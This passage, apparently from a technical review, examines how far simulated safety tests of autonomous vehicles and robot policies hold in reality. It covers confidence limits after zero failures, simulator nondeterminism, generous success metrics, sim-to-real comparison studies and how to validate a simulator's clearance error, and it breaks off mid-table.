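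A team that saw no failures can't estimate r, because all its results are the same. The cautious choice is to use the number of scenarios as the sample size. With 20 scenarios, the upper limit on the failure rate is 14%. Even this assumes that the team drew the scenarios at random from the situations the van will meet, which people who write scenarios by hand seldom do.

Pooling seeds is reasonable when a claim concerns only one scenario. Bulat and colleagues pooled three seeds for each width of the gap between the parked cars because they wanted to know how each program behaves at that width.

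Episodes that the van drove with older software don't count towards n either, unless the team can show that the changes make no difference. If 700 of the 1,000 episodes came from earlier versions, the current version has 300, and its upper limit is 1%. Versions can differ a lot even when the design stays the same. Bulat and colleagues tested three saved versions of a driving program called PlanT 2.0. On gaps too narrow for the car, one version stopped in 3 of 12 runs and the other two never stopped. Bulat and colleagues also never combined results from different versions of the simulator they used for a warehouse robot.

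### Identical runs with different results

Simulators often give different results when they rerun the same scenario with the same software and seed, although engineers usually expect identical ones. For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving program. In 96 of the scenarios (43.6%), the ten runs did not all produce the same violations, and 46 of those scenarios had three or more different outcomes. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave differing results.

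The two figures can't be used to rank the simulators, because Osikowicz and colleagues used different driving programs and scenarios in each. The 43.6% includes every scenario in which the number of violations of any rule changed, so it doesn't mean that the van's collision count would change in almost half of all scenarios. Violations of the rule against driving much slower than the surrounding traffic varied most, followed by collisions with other vehicles. In one scenario, a car on the right sometimes overtook before cutting in, which caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind, which led to a milder collision from which the test car recovered.

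They also compared the recorded sensor data and driving commands, and found that the average similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds. The runs are more alike than you would expect from this figure, because the measure multiplies together the similarity of every observation and every action, and 12 seconds contain 480 of them. An average similarity of 99.5% at each one gives a product of about 10%.

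In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the recordings differed within the first three observations, so the differences usually began as the scenario started up. Bulat and colleagues' runs instead matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. The same scenario and seed produced driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Repeated runs of the same simulation can give different results. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) raised this problem for driving simulators, many of which use video-game engines designed more for performance than for exact repetition. The cause can also lie outside the game engine. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 identical runs differed even without simulated sensor noise, because the programs in the simulation exchanged messages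 at slightly varying times and the car's controller used a solver that does not always return the same answer. *GPUSimBench* (2026) found variation in robot simulators that run many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor. Even with fixed seeds, identical copies within a run could end differently in some setups, and repeated runs could differ in others.

This variation does not invalidate the zero-failure limit if the team draws a new scenario for every episode, but the failure rate then includes the simulator's randomness, which may have no counterpart on the road. The variation is a bigger problem when engineers test a repair. If the van collides in half of all runs of a scenario, it still has a 50% chance of passing the next run after a repair that achieves nothing, but only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

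*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that, across five setups, between 1% and 74% of tests passed on one run and failed on another. Running each test several times and keeping the worst result revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than single runs did. Some of that increase is expected, because a test that runs more often has more chances to fail. Not all the extra failures were realistic. In one, a car that had driven normally in an earlier run left the road, entered a car park and crashed into a building.

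Some researchers discard tests with inconsistent results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) excluded 1% to 5% of its tests for this reason. That can be sensible when training a program to predict test results, but it would bias the failure count in a safety claim, because every discarded test failed at least once.

### What counts as a failure

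A study may report few failures because it defines success generously. Karunakaran and colleagues checked the car's distance from the pedestrian at every time step and counted an episode as a success if the distance was safe in more than 75% of the steps. In a 50-step episode, the car could be too close for 12 steps and the episode would still count as a success, even if it ended in a collision. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary but do not report how many episodes ended in a collision.

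Combined scores can also hide failures. The usual driving score in CARLA is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for violations. A car that stops in front of a blocked road loses credit for most of the route, while one that pushes through takes the penalty and carries on. On the gaps that were too narrow, the program SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs and scored 52.2 on average, while the three programs that stopped every time scored between 37.8 and 40.6. Bulat and colleagues found that another program, BridgeDrive, had pushed a parked car as far as 55 m, though its average score on these gaps was only 36.1.

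A pass without contact may also be a near miss. In a different narrow corridor, three of the programs made 42 such passes. In 15 of them, the car cleared a barrier by less than the 13 cm that Bulat and colleagues allow for a wing mirror. Those 15 passes scored between 86 and 97.

#### Safe because it barely moves

A safety filter that brakes at any uncertainty can prevent almost all collisions by keeping the van from driving far, and a table that lists only collisions will make it look excellent. Suppose the filter stopped the van after 100 m in each of the 1,000 one-kilometre episodes, with no collisions. The van drove only 100 km in total, so the 95% limit becomes one crash every 33 km, ten times worse than before.

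Readers can spot such a filter if the study also reports the distance travelled, the share of trips completed and how often the filter intervened. The CARLA tests that Osikowicz and colleagues used include rules against running out of time, blocking other vehicles and driving much slower than the traffic.

Bulat and colleagues measure decision accuracy, which averages how often the car passes cleanly when it can get through and how often it stops when it should wait. A car that never moves scores 0.50, because it is right whenever it should wait and wrong whenever it could pass. Four of the six learned driving programs scored less than that, one of them by only 0.01. Needless stops also lower the score. TFv6, the best of the six at 0.60, stopped instead of passing some roadside clutter in 20 of 36 runs, including runs in which nothing stuck out into its lane.

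#### Missing counts

Readers cannot check a percentage without its numerator and denominator. "99% safe" may mean 99 safe runs out of 100 or 9,900 out of 10,000, and these results give different upper limits on the failure probability.

Testers sometimes have good reasons to exclude runs. Bulat and colleagues left out one scenario because a vending machine tipped over before any car arrived, and another because the oncoming cars crashed into each other. They named both and gave the reasons, which had nothing to do with how the tested car drove. If the van team had dropped 20 episodes as "simulator errors" without explanation, a reader could check how much the exclusions might matter by counting all 20 as collisions, which would give a collision rate of 20 in 1,020, or about 2%.

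### Tuning and comparison

Engineers improve a system by running it, finding failures and fixing them. If the van team did this on the same 1,000 episodes until no collisions were left, zero collisions was their condition for stopping. The result therefore can't be used to set an upper limit on the collision rate in new episodes.

Choosing the best of several versions can also make a system look safer than it is. A van that collides in 0.3% of episodes has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 new episodes without a collision. If the team tries 20 versions, each equally bad and each on its own 1,000 episodes, the chance that at least one has no collisions is 64%. A paper that reports only that version would show 0 collisions in 1,000 episodes, and readers would not know about the other 19 versions.

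To avoid both problems, the team can set some scenarios aside, finish the software and then run the reserved scenarios once. Changing familiar scenarios can also expose tuning. Fail2Drive, a set of 200 test routes, pairs ordinary routes with versions in which one factor has changed. Bulat and colleagues cite an average fall of 22.8% in leading programs' success rate on the changed routes. Tuning may not explain the whole fall, since some of the changes may make driving harder.

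The baseline matters when a paper claims an improvement. In the tests of Synergistic Simplex, the baseline was a driving system that could not detect the obstacle. This comparison shows that the safety layer works against the fault it was built for. Showing that it is better than existing protection would also require testing an ordinary emergency-braking system, tuned with equal care, on the same obstacles. Karunakaran and colleagues say that their trained pedestrian needs fewer scenarios than random testing, but they did not run a separate set of random tests for comparison.

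Even an expert driver can be a misleading reference. Fail2Drive supplies a rule-based expert with direct access to the simulator's state, and TFv6 and BridgeDrive learned from its demonstrations. When Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine at the edge of the lane, always leaving enough room to pass, the expert hit it in all 36 runs, and so did both models. A study that compared the models only with the expert would have missed this failure.

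Small differences between systems may also be due to chance. For example, a baseline might collide in 3 of 10 runs and a new design in none of 10. If the two systems were equally safe, three collisions in 20 runs would all occur in the baseline's 10 about one time in ten.

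## How often simulation results held on physical vehicles and robots

The van team recorded no collisions in 1,000 simulated episodes, but it might record some if it repeated them on real streets. More simulated runs cannot show how large the difference would be. Researchers measure it by testing the same system in the same situations in simulation and in reality, then comparing the outcomes. Failures that occur only in simulation are false alarms and waste engineers' time, while those that occur only in reality are missed failures and can hurt people.

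### A hesitating pedestrian

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) was an early comparison of simulation results with tests of a full-size car. In its scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and the simulator contained a detailed copy of the test site in California.

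Three numbers defined each test case: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A program drew 1,294 cases at random from set ranges and simulated each one. It marked a case unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its side is 0.95 m away, so a case could be marked unsafe without the car touching the pedestrian. About 2% of the cases were marked unsafe.

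The track tests used a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. Fremont and colleagues therefore chose only seven cases and did 23 runs in total.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
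| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Cases that failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and cases that passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 (93.3%). Because the samples are small, the exact binomial 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24.5% to 91.5% for the simulated failures and 68% to 99.8% for the simulated passes. The results are therefore compatible with almost a third of simulated passes being unsafe on the track. The true uncertainty is larger, because the intervals treat every run as independent, but the eight runs of simulated failures repeat only two cases.

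Even so, the simulation helped identify dangerous cases. If its results had been unrelated to the track results, there would have been less than a 1% chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight.

The one failure that simulation did not predict was a near miss in the first of three track runs. The car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, whereas in simulation it had stayed at least 5.85 m away. In the other two runs, the minimum distances were 6.36 m and 5.73 m. Fremont and colleagues had classed this case as marginal because small changes to the pedestrian's timing led to failures, even though its simulated clearance was larger than the 5.45 m in one of the two cases they classed as robustly safe. Such changes were hard to avoid on the track because an operator started the pedestrian dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. It is therefore useful to check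 how nearby cases turned out, as well as how much clearance the simulated run had.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe runs to find causes. In four, the planning software appeared to be at fault, typically because it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the fifth, the car wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. The sixth ended in the collision, after the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

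### The Skorokhod distance

Some of the disagreement arose because the track runs did not exactly reproduce the planned timing. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate position records, worked out what the pedestrian had actually done, and simulated each run five more times with those values. They then compared the car's real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest mismatch between two movements in space and time.

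Let x(t) and y(t) be the positions in two recordings at time t. Before comparing them, the method may stretch or squeeze the clock of one recording, as long as events stay in the same order. The function r(t) describes this retiming. Each possible retiming has a cost, which is either the largest time shift in seconds or the largest remaining separation in metres, whichever number is greater. The Skorokhod distance is the lowest cost that any retiming can achieve:

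D(x, y) = minimum over r of max( max |r(t) − t| , max |x(t) − y(r(t))| )

If two vans drive the same route at 20 m/s, one a second behind the other, they are always 20 m apart. Shifting one clock by a second makes their recordings match, so the Skorokhod distance between the recordings is 1. Two recordings that differ only at a single point, by 1 m, also have a Skorokhod distance of 1.

A limit on this distance could extend a guarantee from simulation to reality. Suppose the recordings show the car's position relative to the pedestrian, and engineers know that every real run lies within a distance δ of some simulated run. Then every relative position in a real run is within δ metres of one in the simulated run. If the simulated car never comes closer than 2.5 + δ metres, the real car never comes closer than 2.5 metres. Rules with deadlines also need a margin, because each event can shift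 by up to δ seconds. Two events 3 seconds apart in simulation could be up to 3 + 2δ seconds apart in reality.

The average distances for the four runs ranged from 5.05 to 10.88. Fremont and colleagues measured the car's path, not its position relative to the pedestrian, but a limit of similar size on the relative position would be too large to use. The simulated clearance would have to exceed 7.5 m with δ = 5 and 13.5 m with δ = 11, but the largest clearance in any of the seven cases was 5.95 m. Four measured runs also cannot establish a limit that holds for every run.

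Dynamic time warping, which averages the mismatch over the whole path, gave distances of only 0.9 to 1.4. The real and simulated paths were therefore close for most of the drive, and the large Skorokhod distances came from the worst moments, which are the ones that matter for a guarantee that something never happens. The simulated car visibly turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope precisely. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed, by average Skorokhod distances of 1.1 to 3.7.

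### One small car in four setups

The pedestrian tests compared a full simulation with a real car, which makes it hard to tell which simulated part caused a disagreement. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the simulated parts in stages. They tested a small model car on indoor tracks a few metres across in four setups: software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and the real world. The vehicle-in-the-loop tests used only simulated sensor data.

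The tests covered two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single neural network, trained on real images, that turns camera images into driving commands. The modular system has separate parts that detect obstacles with a LiDAR-type depth sensor, plan a path and follow it. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and scenario | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
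|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

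Software simulation predicted none of the modular system's failures at the bend. For the end-to-end system, every failure it predicted at the bend was a false alarm, and it missed every failure in the unfamiliar room. Because the simulation both missed real failures and predicted false ones, no single correction, such as doubling the simulated failure rate, could fix its errors.

Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the simulated camera images, which looked different from the real images the network was trained on. In the unfamiliar room, changes in the real background caused network errors that did not appear in the simulator, where the scenery stayed the same.

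#### Locating the cause

Lambertenghi and colleagues could test the explanation directly on the modular system. They bypassed the obstacle detector and gave the planner each obstacle's true position. The real car then completed all eight runs at the bend without a failure, as did the simulated car. The difference between their paths also fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m, measured by the Fréchet distance, which resembles the Skorokhod distance but ignores timing. The real failures therefore came from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the detector received data that were too clean.

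The simulated car also moved incorrectly. With the same throttle commands, it travelled about 30% further than the real one, and the radius of its left turns was about 45% too small. Despite their size, these errors caused no failures once the planner had the correct obstacle positions. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests almost removed both errors because they use a real car's motion, but they were less accurate than the software simulation on braking distance. The real car took 18 cm to brake, and the software simulation's result was 2 cm too short, while the vehicle-in-the-loop result was 5 cm too long.

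#### What such small samples can show

Some of the contrasts in the table could be due to chance. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 and 4 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as 0 of 3 and 3 of 3 would occur 10% of the time. The difference in the end-to-end system's false alarms at the bend is much harder to attribute to chance, since a split as uneven as 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 would occur less than 1% of the time.

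The underlying failure rates in mixed reality and the real world could differ widely despite the matching results, because 4 failures in 8 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84%. The failure locations are better evidence that mixed reality reproduces real-world behavior. The modular system hit obstacles at the same place in both, but hit a different obstacle in vehicle-in-the-loop tests.

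The study also used a model car, which lacks the suspension and weight distribution of a full-size vehicle, the tracks were simple, and the simulator's graphics were not fully realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that these limits may have exaggerated the gap, although they expect industrial simulators to have similar problems of a different size. The finding that perception mattered more than movement may not apply to a loaded van on a wet road, where a 30% error in movement could determine whether the van stops in time.

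The van team recorded 0 collisions in 1,000 episodes of software-in-the-loop simulation, the setup that missed all the modular system's failures. The monitor depends on a measured distance to the vehicle ahead, and a simulated sensor may be more accurate than a real one. The team could repeat the same scenarios on a closed track, giving the monitor true distances in some runs and sensor readings in others. If the monitor reacts too late only with the sensor readings, the fault is in perception, and more episodes in the same simulator will not reveal it.

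### Ranking robot policies and estimating their success rates

Robot manipulation offers many more comparisons between simulation and reality, most of them from 2025 and 2026. They usually test policies, which are learned programs that choose the robot's movements, often from camera images and a written instruction. Some studies run the policies in a physics simulator. Others use a world model, a neural network that predicts, usually as video, what the robot's cameras would show after each movement.

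Simulation can put policies in the right order and still get every success rate wrong. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot, uses three measures that help to separate the two:

- **Pearson correlation (r)** shows how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means no linear relationship.
- **Mean maximum rank violation** measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and finds the largest real difference in success rate among them. It then averages these differences over all policies, so 0 means no mistakes.
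- **Mean bias error** is the average simulated success rate minus the average real one.

For example, three policies might succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real attempts but 50%, 30% and 10% of simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is then 1 and the rank violation is 0, but the mean bias error is −30 percentage points. If a simulator instead swapped the top two policies, those two would each have a rank violation of 0.2 and the third would have none, for a mean of about 0.13.

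#### The order is often right

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used a video model as a world model to predict how eight policies for a two-armed robot would perform on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions against real runs. The model ranked the policies correctly but predicted lower success rates than the real runs showed.

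Other world models have produced very high correlations between simulated and real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared the simulated results of eight policies with their results on RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots, and found a correlation of 0.989. A wider variety of simulated tasks and surroundings improved the agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 90 sessions each. Its world model received the first image of a session and the policy's sequence of actions, which is an easier test than having the policy choose each action in response to generated images.

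In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), physics simulator results for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because fewer real runs were available.

Some of this evidence is limited. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulated benchmark with real robots on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, using three policies. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on real robots, and the third failed in both. Even when simulation and real tests rank three policies in the same order, that is weak evidence by itself, because a random ranking would match one time in six.

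#### The rates are less reliable

The simulator in *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies in the same order as real-world tests on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. However, it underestimated their success rates by 7 to 14 percentage points in all but one comparison.

Simulation can also overestimate real performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its world model than on the real robot. *WorldComposer* (2026) found simulated rates close to the real ones across three tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Determining the size and direction of a new simulator's error requires comparing its results with real runs.

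An error of 7 percentage points matters little when a robot succeeds in half of its attempts, but it would be 70 times the limit for a van that is meant to keep its collision rate below 0.1% of episodes.

A simulator can help engineers choose which versions of a policy to test physically, even when its success rates are inaccurate. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tracked simulated and real success rates as policies trained. For one policy that packs toys, both rates peaked at 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000. In some other cases, the simulated rates differed from the real ones but followed the same trend.

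#### When the order breaks down

The correlation between simulated and real results depends on the simulator and on what changes between tests. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five policies. Their average rank correlations with the real results, which reflect only the order of the policies, were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. The ranking from one simulator, VLA-Arena, matched the real one exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the lighting or the image quality. The real ranking was uncertain because each policy had only five real runs per task and type of change.

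Briefly training the policies on data from the best of the three simulators raised that simulator's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. The researchers warn that too much of this training can hide how well a policy copes with new situations.

Simulated and real results can agree less when harder tasks are included. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 for general tasks but fell to 0.74 when the researchers included three precision tasks, on which the policy did badly in simulation. Behaviour can also differ even when success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in the two settings.

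Simulator settings can also affect whether results hold on real robots. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested world models that generate each prediction in several steps. With only two steps, some of them ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on the real robot. Researchers who validated a world model with one number of steps would need to validate it again if they ran their main experiment with fewer.

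High correlations are also easier to obtain when the policies differ widely. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for policies with a broad range of success rates. When the Gemini Robotics Team gave robots unfamiliar objects, every policy did poorly, and the world model distinguished between them less well. The van team faces a similar problem with software that rarely fails. If its old software collides in 0.2% of episodes and its new software in 0.1%, a simulator's success in separating good robot policies from poor ones is little evidence that it can separate these two.

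### Predicting unsafe behaviour

A simulator may predict task success well but safety violations badly. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three robot-arm policies on household tasks, in simulation and on a physical robot. They separately counted task successes and safety violations, such as knocking something over, and defined a safe success as completing the task without a violation. The comparison covered twelve combinations of policy, task and test condition, each run 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the physical robot.

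| Measure | Correlation between simulated and physical rates |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Safe success | 0.88 |
| Safety violations | 0.09 |

In all four settings, the simulation and the physical tests ranked the policies by safe success in the same order. Simulated and physical violation rates, however, were almost unrelated. Of the six cases where the simulation gave one policy a higher violation rate than another, the physical tests showed the same order in only two. A reader who saw only the 0.88 figure could wrongly conclude that the simulator predicts how often the robot does something dangerous.

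The low correlation has several possible explanations besides a poor simulator. With twelve data points, a correlation of 0.09 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Each violation rate is also uncertain, since 3 violations in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 27%. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the physical runs while an automatic monitor judged the simulated ones. Peng and colleagues call this an initial study and do not claim that their simulator gives calibrated predictions of real safety.

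Some of the same unsafe behaviour appeared both in simulation and on physical robots, though at different frequencies. One policy opened a drawer only after knocking over an object in the way, first in simulation and then on the physical robot. The Gemini Robotics Team also searched for dangerous behaviour in their world model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. The team recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. These examples show that the method can find real hazards, but not how often it raises false alarms or misses hazards, and the team does not report the share of predictions that came true. The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated video.

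World models also vary in how well they predict the way a robot fails. PlayWorld's predicted mix of failures broadly matched the real mix for several policies. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on two real tasks, using four versions of a policy for each. The model that best predicted how failure types varied between versions when the robot swept up trash had a correlation of 0.51 on that task, but −0.21 when the robot collected clothes, which is worse than no prediction. With four versions per task, both correlations are very uncertain, but they give no reason to trust a world model on one task because it worked on another.

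### What to expect from simulation

The table applies these results to four common uses of simulation. It covers studies that did not compare their simulations with physical tests of the same system in the same situations.

| Use | Results of physical checks | What a reader may expect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate failures | Simulated pedestrian failures were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs. The model car's end-to-end system failed 5 of 5 simulated runs at the bend and no real ones. | Useful leads that need a physical check. Finding no failures does not show that none exist. |
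| Comparing versions | Simulators often ranked robot policies correctly, but average rank correlations for three simulators ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. | A reasonable way to choose versions for physical testing, if they differ clearly. Small differences need physical evidence. |
| Estimating rates | Success rates were often several points too low and sometimes too high. Simulated and physical violation rates were almost unrelated in one study. | A rough indication of success at best. Rare collisions need much stronger evidence. |
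| Clearing a system for use | The model car's modular system passed 8 of 8 simulated runs at the bend and failed 4 of 8 real ones. One of 15 track runs of simulated pedestrian passes was unsafe. | Not enough by itself, however many simulated runs the system passes. |

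## Showing that a simulator is accurate enough for the claim

A team can rely more on a simulator once it has measured the simulator's errors against physical tests of the team's own system. Engineers call this validation and distinguish it from verification. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as determining how far a model complies with its specification, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. A simulator of the van could pass verification but fail validation if its code solved the equations of motion correctly for a van whose brakes respond faster than the real ones.

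### From the decision to the safety result

For the van, the procedure has six steps:

1. State the decision that the simulator must support. The van team has to decide whether the van keeps clear of a vehicle ahead that makes an emergency stop. The number that matters is the clearance, the smallest gap between the two vehicles during the episode. The team also sets its limit on acceptable error now, before any results can influence the choice.
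2. Check the code. The team runs cases with known answers: a van that brakes at a constant 6 m/s² from 20 m/s should stop in 33.3 m. It also halves the simulator's time step. With steps of 0.1 s, a van at 20 m/s moves 2 m at a time, and if shorter steps change the clearance noticeably, the original ones were too long.
3. Calibrate the simulator on one set of physical tests. The team adjusts settings that it does not know exactly, such as the brake lag or the noise in the distance sensor, until the simulated runs match the measured ones.
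4. Test the simulator on another set. The team stops adjusting it, enters the conditions of physical runs that played no part in the calibration, and compares the predicted clearances with the measured ones.
5. State the range of conditions that these tests covered, such as speeds of 10 to 20 m/s on dry and wet asphalt.
6. Carry the measured error into the safety result.

The fourth step needs separate data because a wrong simulator can fit its calibration data perfectly. Suppose the real van has a brake lag of 0.2 s and then brakes at 6 m/s², so it stops from 20 m/s in 37.3 m. A simulator with no lag matches this distance if it brakes at 5.36 m/s². But from 10 m/s, the real van stops in 10.3 m and the simulated van in 9.3 m, so the simulator overstates the clearance by a metre. Held-out runs at 10 m/s would reveal the mistake. If the team then uses those runs to correct the simulator, the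 runs become calibration data, and the team needs new ones to test the corrected version.

### Calculating the clearance the van needs

Suppose the held-out track runs show that the simulator overstates the van's clearance by 0.3 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 m. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution and these two values are well estimated, 95% of the errors are smaller than

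0.3 + 1.645 × 0.8 ≈ 1.6 m

The factor is 1.645 because 95% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. A simulated clearance must therefore exceed about 1.6 m before the team can be 95% confident that the real clearance is positive. A simulated clearance of 1 m does not pass, even though it is more than three times the average error, because the chance that the real vehicles would touch is still about 19%.

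The calculation treats 0.3 m and 0.8 m as exact, which is reasonable only after many track runs. With n runs, the limit becomes 0.3 + t × 0.8 × √(1 + 1/n), where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger for small samples.

| Held-out track runs | Simulated clearance needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 m |
| 10 | 1.8 m |
| 30 | 1.7 m |
| Very many | 1.6 m |

The 95% applies to one episode. If all 1,000 episodes behind claim (b) had a simulated clearance of exactly 1.6 m, about 50 of them would end in a collision on a real road. To carry the error into the whole result, the team has to look at how close each episode came. Suppose the simulated clearances were as follows:

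| Simulated clearance | Episodes | Chance of a real collision in each | Expected real collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m or more | 940 | Negligible | 0.00 |
| 3 m | 40 | 0.04% | 0.01 |
| 2 m | 15 | 1.7% | 0.25 |
| 1 m | 5 | 19% | 0.95 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1.2 |

The simulator recorded no collisions in 1,000 episodes, but the expected number for the same episodes on a real road is about 1.2. Most of that risk comes from the five episodes that came closest to a collision, so the team should stage those on the track first.

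An average can also hide a difference between conditions. Suppose half the track runs were on dry asphalt and had an average error of zero, while the other half were on wet asphalt and had an average error of 0.6 m. The overall average is still 0.3 m. If the spread is the same in both conditions, the limit is about 1.2 m on dry roads and 1.8 m on wet ones. A simulated clearance of 1.7 m on a wet road would then pass the overall test even though it is below the wet-road limit.

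Under a normal distribution, keeping the chance of contact to one in a million requires a simulated clearance of about 4.1 m, but this figure depends on the distribution's far tail, as the friction thresholds did. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about the distribution's shape, as one way to set limits from paired simulated and physical runs. With 19 held-out runs, the next run is no more likely than any of the others to have the largest error of the 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that its error will be no larger than the largest so far. Reaching 99.9% takes 999 runs. The method does assume that the new case comes from the same mix of situations as the tested ones, and its guarantee holds on average across cases, not for each scenario.

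### What published studies compare with reality

Most published research on the reality gap aims to improve simulators. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 179 (76%) propose a way to reduce the gap, and 132 compare simulation directly with reality. A study can show that its new simulator is more accurate than the old one without showing that the remaining error is small enough for any particular decision.

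The survey groups the most relevant measurements into four families: what the sensors deliver, how the system drives, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Measuring more than one family matters because an error in the simulated sensor data affects a safety claim only if it changes how the vehicle drives and that change alters the outcome. More realistic images may make no difference to the driving, while a small timing error can change the result for a van that only just stops in time. Measuring image quality alone can't distinguish these cases. The 61 studies did not necessarily trace errors from one family to the next. The survey also covers only peer-reviewed work, so it may miss companies' private validation.

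Lambertenghi and colleagues classify each of a test's six components as real, simulated or something in between. The table lists a physical check of each component for the van.

| Component | What it includes | A physical check for the van's clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road and its conditions | Measure the slope and grip of the test track |
| Actors | Other road users and how they behave | Record how hard the vehicle ahead brakes |
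| Perception | The sensors and the data they deliver | Compare the sensed gap with an independent measurement |
| Localisation | The van's estimate of its own position and motion | Compare its estimated speed with a reference instrument |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and the van's movement | Measure the delay and stopping distance after a brake command |
| Control computer | The processor and the driving software | Time the final computer from sensor reading to brake command |

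Checking five of the six does not make up for neglecting the sixth. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. If the van team measures braking distance to the centimetre but gives the simulated monitor perfect distances, it has no evidence about clearance when the real sensor is wrong. The model car's modular system failed at the bend for a similar reason.

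#### Building with real data and testing with real data

The survey classifies the six components twice for each study, once for the proposed method and once for whatever the researchers compared it with. This separates real data used in a simulator from real data used to test its predictions. For example, the van team could rebuild its delivery streets from laser scans and fill them with traffic recorded there. The simulator would then contain plenty of real data, but nobody would have checked its predictions against the real van's behavior.

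Recordings can show whether a detector finds the car in a real image, but not whether the van would have stopped in time, because the van's actions change its later camera images. If the van brakes later than the vehicle that made the recording, the next image should show the car ahead closer, and the recording contains no such image. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore say that claims about driving behaviour need evidence that includes this feedback. Learned simulators have the same weakness, since one that reproduces its recordings well may still be wrong when the vehicle leaves the recorded path.

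A single agreement rate can also hide the errors that matter. Suppose the van team runs 100 scenarios both in simulation and on the track:

| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
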